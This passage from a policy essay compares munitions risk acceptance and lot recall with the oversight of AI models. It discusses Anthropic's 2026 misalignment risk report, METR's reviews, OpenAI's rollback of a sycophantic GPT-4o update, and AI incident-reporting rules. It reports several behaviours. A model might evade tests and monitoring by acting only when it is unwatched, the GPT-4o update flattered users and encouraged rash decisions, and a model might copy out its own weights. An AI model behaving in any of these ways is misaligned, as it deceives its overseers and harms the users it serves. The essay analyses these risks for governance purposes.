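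The users' representative, who takes part throughout the system's life, is a partial check on this. MIL-STD-882E calls for a representative equal in rank to the official who accepts the risk, so a junior officer does not have to contradict a general to protect a gun crew's interests.

Before the program exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, its lead systems engineer has to document that the right official has accepted the risk. The program manager reports these decisions at technical reviews. A major program also keeps a summary of its hazards, their status and the outside safety reviews it needs. Officials who decide whether to field the weapon have to consider every Serious and High risk. The US Air Force's *AFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AFLCMCSUP* (2023), a supplement to its safety rules, requires one Air Force acquisition centre to keep a database of such risks that safety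 offices at higher headquarters can access.

A risk acceptance is valid only for a particular configuration, use and environment, according to NDIA. An AI company that followed the same rule would need a new acceptance whenever it gave a model new tools, removed a classifier or opened the model to a new group of users.

### Anthropic's argument that the risk was low

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering its models up to 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, whereas in February it had rated the same risk as very low (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The misalignment part of the report mainly covered Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release.

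In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the rating rests on eight claims. The company separates misalignment it already knows about from misalignment it may have missed. It also separates pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, from the context-dependent kind, which would appear only in certain situations. In outline, it argues as follows:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that testers have not seen.
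2. The misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. Severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe context-dependent misalignment that it has missed is low.
5. If known or context-dependent misalignment did threaten a catastrophe, Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent it.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment.
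7. The company has considered the important ways a catastrophe could happen.
8. The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

The evidence for the third claim comes from experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to produce misalignment, an examination of how Anthropic trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. The safeguards supporting the fifth and sixth claims include automated monitoring of how staff use the models, sandboxes, reviews of proposed code changes, and security for the model weights.

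The argument has two main barriers, like a fuze. Severe misalignment is unlikely, and if it occurs, safeguards may still stop the harm. With invented figures, a 2 percent chance of severe misalignment and a 40 percent chance that the safeguards fail would give

0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent

That calculation holds only if 40 percent is the failure rate for a model that has already passed the tests. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. A misaligned model that recognised tests well enough to pass them might also recognise when it was being monitored, and act only when it was not. The same ability would then get it past both the tests and the monitoring, and the risk could approach the full 2 percent.

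Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. Its review may have caught errors, but it adds little to the argument that Claude can be trusted, because a misaligned model could approve a flawed assessment of itself.

Anthropic disclosed several of its own failures in the report. The Next Web highlights one from the section on biological and chemical weapons, which says that until April 2026 the company ran 133 million chats with contractors without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. thezvi lists others in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and without restrictions. These admissions make the rest of the report more credible, but they also show that safeguards Anthropic had designed were sometimes switched off or missing. The munitions standard guards against such failures by requiring engineers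 to verify that a control works before they count it as reducing risk.

### What METR could see

METR is an independent group that evaluates AI models. Three of its staff published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it removed nothing. METR did not change any of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments.

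METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. Its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. The same reasoning applied to Codex and missile design. But that reasoning gets weaker with each new model, and Anthropic warns that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. When a model becomes capable enough, the case for its safety will have to rest on the safeguards and training that METR found less convincing.

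Jurkovic and colleagues nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

These criticisms are compatible with METR's agreement about the rating. To see why, suppose a reviewer starts with a 10 percent belief that the risk is higher than low. Suppose also that the company's methods would produce a rating of "low" 95 percent of the time when the risk really is low, and 80 percent of the time when it is higher. After seeing a rating of "low", the reviewer should put the chance of a higher risk at

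(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 8.6%

The report has barely changed the reviewer's estimate. If the methods missed a higher risk only 5 percent of the time, the same rating would have cut the probability of a higher risk to about 0.6 percent. "Low" is the best guess in both cases, but only the methods with the 5 percent miss rate give much reason to rely on it. The numbers are invented, and METR did not publish its judgment in this form.

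METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk of its models automating research and development was very low. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". From the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. It accepted the rating because of what people had learned since the model's release, including from METR's own tests. A munitions official could not use such evidence to approve a first fielding, because it comes only after the decision.

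### More access and less to publish

In October Anthropic changed the terms for outside reviewers. Akinai (2026) writes in a Japanese news report that six METR staff received roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic also gave up its power to veto what METR publishes about risk.

The first results appeared in November. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research by then. A company should use a threshold like this to decide when to take more precautions, so a dispute over whether a model has crossed it matters even if catastrophe is unlikely.

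Outsiders cannot resolve that dispute. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could report that Anthropic had removed material and describe it in general terms. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it.

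Anthropic's reason is fair, because publishing a faster way to train models could increase the risk that METR was assessing. Armed forces keep weapon designs secret for similar reasons, but they can show them to cleared officials who can stop the program, which METR cannot do. The researcher Ajeya Cotra raises a more basic problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. She worries that people are planning to audit AI companies before anyone knows what a sound audit would check.

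### The two procedures compared

| Question | US weapon | Anthropic's models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the risk? | An official whose rank depends on the risk level | Anthropic, under its own policy |
| Who can refuse? | That official, and the users' representative for Serious and High risks | Anthropic's leadership; METR could only disagree |
| Who bears the harm? | Mostly troops, and civilians near an accident | Potentially anyone |
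| What evidence is required? | Hazard analysis in a standard form, and proof that each control works | An argument that Anthropic designed, supported by tests and monitoring |
| What becomes public? | Usually little, though government auditors can examine the records | A long report with some material removed, and METR's review |

The military procedure is clearer about who decides. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says the company's policy gives its chief executive, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust opportunities to block major advances in capability. This involves more than one person's judgment, but all of them are part of Anthropic's own governance. thezvi points out that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, so outsiders ultimately have to trust the company.

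Neither procedure represents everyone at risk. In the munitions procedure, the users' representative speaks for the troops who will handle the shell, but no one speaks for the people who live along the ammunition trucks' route. Anthropic's procedure gives no comparable say to the people who would be harmed in a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI model, most of whom would never have been Anthropic's customers.

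Anthropic publishes much more than a munitions program does. Its report is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post. Anyone can look for weak steps in the report's argument, but the public will probably learn which risks an official accepted for a fuze only through an auditor or a leak.

The word "low" also means different things in the two procedures, since a potentially fatal hazard is always at least Medium under MIL-STD-882E. The standard would still be a poor scale for the disasters that AI companies worry about. Its top category starts at one death and has no upper limit, so a hazard that could kill a million people gets the same severity as one that could kill a single soldier. If the larger disaster had a probability just under one in a million, the expected number of deaths would be

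1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1

and the matrix would call the risk Medium. A program manager could accept it alone. Anyone who adapts the military procedure to AI would need at least one more severity category and a more senior person to sign for it.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Khlaaf, who led the Codex hazard analysis, thinks companies should not set these limits. She and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that a society should decide through democratic deliberation how much risk to human life it will tolerate. They say that risk analysis for nuclear systems during the Cold War established tolerances that engineers still apply to defence and other safety-critical systems. Governments have agreed no equivalent for AI, so AI companies and safety organisations have set their own tolerances. Khlaaf and Myers West think talk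 of an arms race has made these too permissive. They also accuse developers of replacing established safety terms with vague ones. They want AI models in military use to meet the tolerances that already apply to other military systems.

Anthropic's report gives their argument some support. Between February and August, the company revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. These revisions are not evidence of bad faith, since a revision can correct a badly chosen threshold. But Anthropic can revise its own policy, while a munitions program needs formal approval under its military department's policy to adjust its definitions or risk matrix.

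However, the history of military thresholds is less democratic than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. McAllister and Turner traced the one-in-a-million figure to a committee and the munitions field, and voters never debated it. Its authority comes from long use and from officials who have to answer to Congress when a weapon kills its crew.

Developers have a practical case for their frameworks. When companies began publishing them in 2023, no regulator had rules for catastrophic risk from AI, and few people outside the companies could test the models well. A written policy at least lets outsiders accuse a company of breaking it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies. Nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight for halting its development. All 12 describe some form of oversight and a process for updating the policy.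 Microsoft argues that its qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while understanding of AI risk is still developing. Flexibility is valuable here because a law that defined dangerous capabilities in 2023 would have described models that few people still use.

Coverage is uneven, though. According to METR, Cohere's policy had no condition for halting either deployment or development. The 12 companies did not include Moonshot or any other Chinese company.

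Some of these frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it and describe how they set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The EU's code of practice asks companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk. Both make it harder for a developer to ignore its own threshold, but they leave most of the choice of threshold to the developer, so they do not answer Khlaaf and Myers West's objection about who should set it.

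Developers can also reply that the military judges the risk of weapons it wants. The program manager, the executive officer, the acquisition executive and the users' representative all work for the department that ordered the shell. Even the independent review teams that the 2020 instruction requires can come from the same organisation if the program is small.

This is a strong objection to the view that the military procedure is impartial, but the Department does partly separate the people who develop a weapon from those who judge it. The acquisition executive must choose reviewers who are independent of the program office, and they report directly to that executive. The Government Accountability Office, which is outside the Department, can publish embarrassing findings, as it did about the weapons lost in Afghanistan. An acquisition executive also has no shares that rise in value when the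 shell enters service. AI companies could separate builders from reviewers without waiting for a law, but they cannot give outsiders the same authority on their own, because a company can usually withdraw a veto right it has granted.

### An outside authority

The US government has tried to create one, starting with a voluntary scheme. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). According to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), it also deals with cybersecurity and enforcing cybercrime laws. National security agencies could get early access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities. But the order gives the government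 no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

Ten days later, Lutnick's letter led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter relied on export law and had no formal connection to the voluntary scheme, but it probably made other companies less willing to refuse a request from the same administration.

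The White House finished the detailed framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News reported on 10 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that it was still unpublished. In mid-October, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to the framework, or whether a company that took part could still share its models with foreign governments.

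In military risk acceptance, a contractor can look up which official has to sign and which definitions apply, even when the weapon itself is classified. A secret framework lacks this feature, one of the most useful in the military process. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI systems entirely on "institutional faith" instead of evidence they can verify. That objection applies equally to an unpublished government test and a company's redacted report.

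Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The original FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July that Trahan co-sponsored, would have set uniform national standards for outside audits, incident reporting and risk assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

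| Arrangement | Who decides | On what evidence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The company | Government assessment of up to 30 days before release | Signed on 2 June; voluntary |
| Autumn framework | Officially the company; in practice, according to critics, the administration | Government testing; the terms were unpublished in mid-October | Final since August |
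| FRONTIER Act | The company, unless the new regulator blocks the model | Tests by independent verification organisations, without binding federal safety standards | Revised bill; not law |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, which must approve a model before release | Tests by independent verification organisations | Introduced; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | The commerce secretary, who can block a model | Tests by government evaluators inside the companies, against government safety standards | Discussion draft; not law |

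The MONITOR Act comes closest to the munitions rule that somebody must formally accept the remaining risk before a weapon reaches its users. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. But the munitions rule applies before any exposure, including a test, and approval only before release would come too late for the danger Anthropic was rating. The company considered catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company, and it never meant to release Model 2.

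The SAFE AI Act would cover this gap by having government evaluators test models before internal use as well. It would also let CAISI, the federal centre that tested Fable 5's safeguards, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. People who are harmed would still have no say beforehand, but they could bring a claim because developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

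Letting the commerce secretary make the final decision is also risky. Lutnick's order in June shut out millions of harmless users based on evidence that the public never saw. The government also buys these models, so an administration might accept too much risk because it wants to use a model, or reject an acceptable risk because it is in a dispute with the developer. The law could limit both problems by requiring the secretary to publish reasons and letting a court review them. Verification organisations would be further from politics, but they would have a reason to please developers if developers could choose and pay them.

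The administration is already moving towards outside auditors without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. METR's experience suggests that an auditor's access and freedom to publish will matter more than when a company hires it.

Congress has been slower. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats, who sponsor most of these proposals, will then control Congress, but they would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the commerce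 secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. At its recent pace of one risk report every six months, Anthropic would accept the risk from its own models about three more times during those 18 months.

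## Recall and incident reporting: OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

Some faults appear only after an official has accepted the risk and the product is in use. An army then has to find every item that may share the fault and stop soldiers from using it. The provider of a hosted model has a similar job but can do part of it faster.

### How the Army withdraws a faulty lot

Factories make ammunition in numbered batches called lots. Because the rounds in a lot come from the same production run, a fault in one is a reason to suspect the others. The U.S. Army's ammunition management guide, *DA PAM 700–16* (2017), explains that a good lot history lets managers reclassify a whole lot based on how a single item performed. The Army keeps inspection records and suspensions in a central database, and staff check a lot's records before shipping or issuing it.

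A unit has to report a malfunction, such as a dud, a misfire or a shell that goes off too early, even if nobody was hurt. The senior person present stops the firing, calls an ammunition specialist and keeps people from moving the debris. The specialist gathers the facts and sends a preliminary report, by the fastest means possible if the malfunction is serious. The Army suspends the lot until it has decided what to do with the remaining stock.

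Older Army course material gives more detail on timing. According to *Identification Of Responsibilities*, the local officer suspends the lot and reports immediately, even during combat, and the responsible command then sends suspension notices to all the major Army commands. If the malfunction may need an in-depth on-site investigation, that command has 24 hours from the preliminary report to make its first decision, according to *Responsibilities When the DAITM is Used*. The command can also suspend every lot of one variant of a munition if the fault may lie in the design.

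If engineers confirm that a munitions lot is unsafe, the suspension becomes permanent. Units report how much of it they hold, and the Army tells them within 90 days what to do with it, which may mean further inspection, repair or destruction.

Investigators also have to rule out a worn gun or bad storage. Units enter the number of rounds that failed, the weapon's serial number and the date of its last overhaul on the U.S. Marine Corps' malfunction report form, *NAVMC 11893*. In the Corps' sample report, dated 15 July 2009, the ammunition had been lying outside under a tarpaulin in 115°F heat before firing, and the unit had already suspended the lot locally.

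Recalls are harder when the owners are civilians. In June 2025, The Shooting Wire's *Magtech 5.56 x 45mm Ball M193 RECALL* (2025) carried Magtech's warning that three lots of rifle cartridges might contain the wrong amount of powder. Magtech prints the lot number on the top flap of each 50-round box, so an owner who had thrown away the box would have had trouble checking whether their cartridges were affected. All three lot numbers end in 24. If that means they were made in 2024, at least five months passed between production and recall.

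### What OpenAI changed and what its tests missed

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

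A week later, OpenAI published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI uses several reward signals to score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included newer data and changes to how the model uses memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

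The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including those of the model's behaviour. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions, seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good test results and launched the update.

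OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then relied on users' approval to check the result, so answers that won a thumbs-up by flattery in training could also win one in the A/B test. This is like fitting a fuze with two locks that the same jolt can open. OpenAI overruled its expert testers, whose check did not depend on whether users were pleased.

The company watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions a provider adds to each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday. Some people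 therefore had the faulty model for up to five days, including about one day for the rollback.

Outsiders had little information at first. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and thought the differences might explain the flattery. But OpenAI had changed the prompt on Sunday as a remedy, so the differences do not show that the old prompt caused the problem. The programmer Simon Willison had called OpenAI's first statement thin. Willison (2025) compared the second to a good service outage report, which engineers write so that others can learn from a failure.

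OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its launch tests and give more weight to the judgment of hands-on testers. Deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. The company also planned to let some users volunteer to test updates early, and promised to announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations. These changes address the right failures. The promise about testers will be the hardest to keep, because it requires the company to delay a product because of an impression that nobody can yet measure.

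### Faster recall of a less stable product

An Army suspension notice can go out as quickly as OpenAI's rollback did, but it works only if every unit receives it, finds the rounds and sets them aside. When a provider replaces a hosted model, users don't have to do anything and cannot keep using the faulty version by mistake. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 in June had the same advantage.

ChatGPT's users also kept a working product because OpenAI could restore an earlier version. An army that suspends a munition may have no substitute. The older course material has a category for suspensions that leave less than half of an item's stockpile serviceable or keep a unit from carrying out its mission. A provider would be in a similar position if it found the same fault in all its recent versions.

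The system that lets OpenAI recall a model quickly also spreads faults quickly. OpenAI released the update to nearly all its users in two days, which no ammunition factory could do. If it had first released the update to 1 percent of them, about 5 million people would have had the faulty model that weekend instead of 500 million. But a smaller release would have helped only if someone was looking for the right problem, since the A/B test had already exposed real users to the model without revealing the fault.

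A munition also keeps a fixed configuration, while a provider can change a hosted model without changing its name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in its first year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. It did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The Army requires adequate testing of any change to a munition. It may also require new tests when it buys the same item from a different contractor, or after a break in production of more than two years. OpenAI tested its update, but its customers had no reason to repeat their own tests. A school that had approved GPT-4o for its pupils in March would have been using a noticeably different model, under the same name, for several days in late April.

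Recall is impossible for published weights and incomplete even for hosted models. OpenAI could not take back the advice that the updated model had already given. If a user had left a job or stopped taking a medicine because ChatGPT praised the idea, restoring the old version would not have prompted them to reconsider.

### What a model's lot number would need to record

"GPT-4o" is the equivalent of "M795". It names a type of product but doesn't identify a batch. To do the work of a lot number, a provider would need a separate record for each version, and would have to start a new one whenever it changed anything that affects the answers. The record would include:

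- a hash of the weights, meaning a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it
- the system prompt and settings, and the classifiers, tools and memory features that the provider runs with the model
- what changed in training since the last version, including the reward signals
- the tests on that exact combination, with the testers' doubts as well as the scores
- the dates on which the version was in use, and which users had it
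- known faults, and the version that replaced it

The provider would also have to attach the version number to every answer. A model's name may not identify which model replied, because Claude Opus 4.8 takes over when Fable 5's classifiers block a request. With version numbers, a hospital that received a warning could search its own files for every letter the faulty version had drafted, without the provider needing to read any of them.

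The Army also sends five pounds of each new lot of bulk propellant to a laboratory, which monitors the sample for the rest of the propellant's life and compares it with stock from the field. A provider could likewise keep every version it has released so that investigators could try to reproduce a bad answer. A stored model doesn't age as propellant does, and every copy is identical, so a fault in the weights is in all of them. But the fault can be difficult to reproduce because providers usually add some randomness to a model's answers. OpenAI also found that a user's stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, so investigators might need those memories and the whole conversation, which many people would not want a company to keep.

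For open-weight models, a hash would work like the number on the flap of an ammunition box. Anyone with a copy of the model could check whether a warning applied to it. But fine-tuning changes the hash and may leave the fault in place.

Congress may soon require a simple form of these records for military systems. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes a registry of version history, performance and security status for models on the Department of Defense's shared AI platforms. The same section sets a goal of making new AI systems available there within 30 days of their public release, which would leave little time to test each version.

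### Who must report an AI incident

OpenAI explained its failure because it chose to. Reporting rules for AI are newer and patchier than those for ammunition.

| Rule | What developers or users must report | To whom | How soon | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January |
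| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Applies to companies that signed it |
| House defence bill | Incidents and vulnerabilities in the Department of Defense's AI systems | An official whom the secretary designates | "Prompt", with no number of days | Passed by the House; not law |
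| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Security incidents and worrying behaviour in frontier models supplied to the Department | The under secretary for research and engineering | 72 hours or 7 days, depending on the incident | Introduced in the Senate; not law |

California's deadlines come from the text of the statute reproduced by Counsel Stack. The statute defines an incident narrowly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and theft of or tampering with weights that causes death or injury. The law also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

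Under the rule on weights, a developer would therefore not have to report a theft of its weights until someone was hurt. That is late, because the developer loses custody as soon as the copy is taken. The EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious breach of this kind. U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would give military suppliers 72 hours and would also cover attempted thefts, including a model's attempts to copy out its own weights.

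Ammunition rules cover failures that hurt nobody, so the Army can learn about a bad lot from a harmless dud. The House committee's draft from May similarly covers AI systems that could foreseeably have caused significant harm, as well as those that cause unintended harm, operate outside approved limits or seriously degrade a mission. For the most serious incidents, the Department would have to write a plan to correct the fault and confirm that its measures were in place before using the system again, which is close to suspending an ammunition lot.

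Lawyers at Wiley note in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that no federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents. They say the draft leaves unclear who would have to report, and warn that its broad definitions could make contractors reluctant to show the government unfinished models. Any rule that covers near misses will cause some reluctance, but precise examples of what to report would reduce it.

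The programme was in the defence bill that the House passed by 219 to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk. The Senate had not passed its version by early December. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Senate leaders hoped to attach an agreed defence bill to a package needed by 11 December to keep the government funded. They had not yet released its text.

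California accepts reports from the public as well as from developers, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law. From 2027 the emergency office will publish a yearly summary of incidents, but McGuireWoods (2025) says the information will be anonymised and combined. An Army suspension notice is useful because it names the lot, whereas this summary may reveal trends but would not let customers find out whether the model they run has a known fault.

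### When the model did what its user asked

When a working shell hits the wrong house, ammunition officers don't treat it as a malfunction, and other investigators ask who chose the target and why. Malfunctions are harder to separate from other failures in AI incidents. The April update gave many users answers they liked, and OpenAI's reward signals had encouraged those answers, but the answers still broke the company's written rules for its models.

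SB 53 can cover harm that a user requested, but only on a very large scale. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the statute also counts serious injuries. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the law excludes information from a model if people can find it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. If a chatbot gave someone a weapon recipe that was also in a library book, that would not be a reportable incident. This limit is sensible, but a dispute over whether two texts are similar enough could take longer than the 15 days allowed for reporting.

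Like the definition of a mishap, the House draft depends on the word "unintended", but it does not specify whose intention matters. Suppose an employee uses an approved military model to write malware and steals data with it. The employee intended the harm, but the Department did not. On a literal reading, the case would more clearly count as an incident if the Department had forbidden such requests and the model answered anyway, because the model would then have operated outside its approved limits.

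A better rule would start from what the provider had said the model should do. If a user gets a forbidden answer with a jailbreak, a safeguard has failed, and the provider should record an incident even though the user is satisfied. If the provider allowed the request and the answer contributed to serious harm, that is a reason to review the permission. Similarly, under the munitions standard, an accepted risk can go back to the official who accepted it after a mishap report. Providers should not report harmless answers that a criminal happened to find useful, as a burglar might find a street map useful, because reporting all such cases would make the serious ones harder to find.

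Such a rule still depends on someone connecting the harm to the model. A gun crew sees its own misfire, but the provider of a hosted model usually sees only the request and the answer, and the developer of an open-weight model sees neither. California's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident, which could be months after the harm. The state's public reporting channel is valuable because a victim or a police officer may know about the harm long before the developer does.
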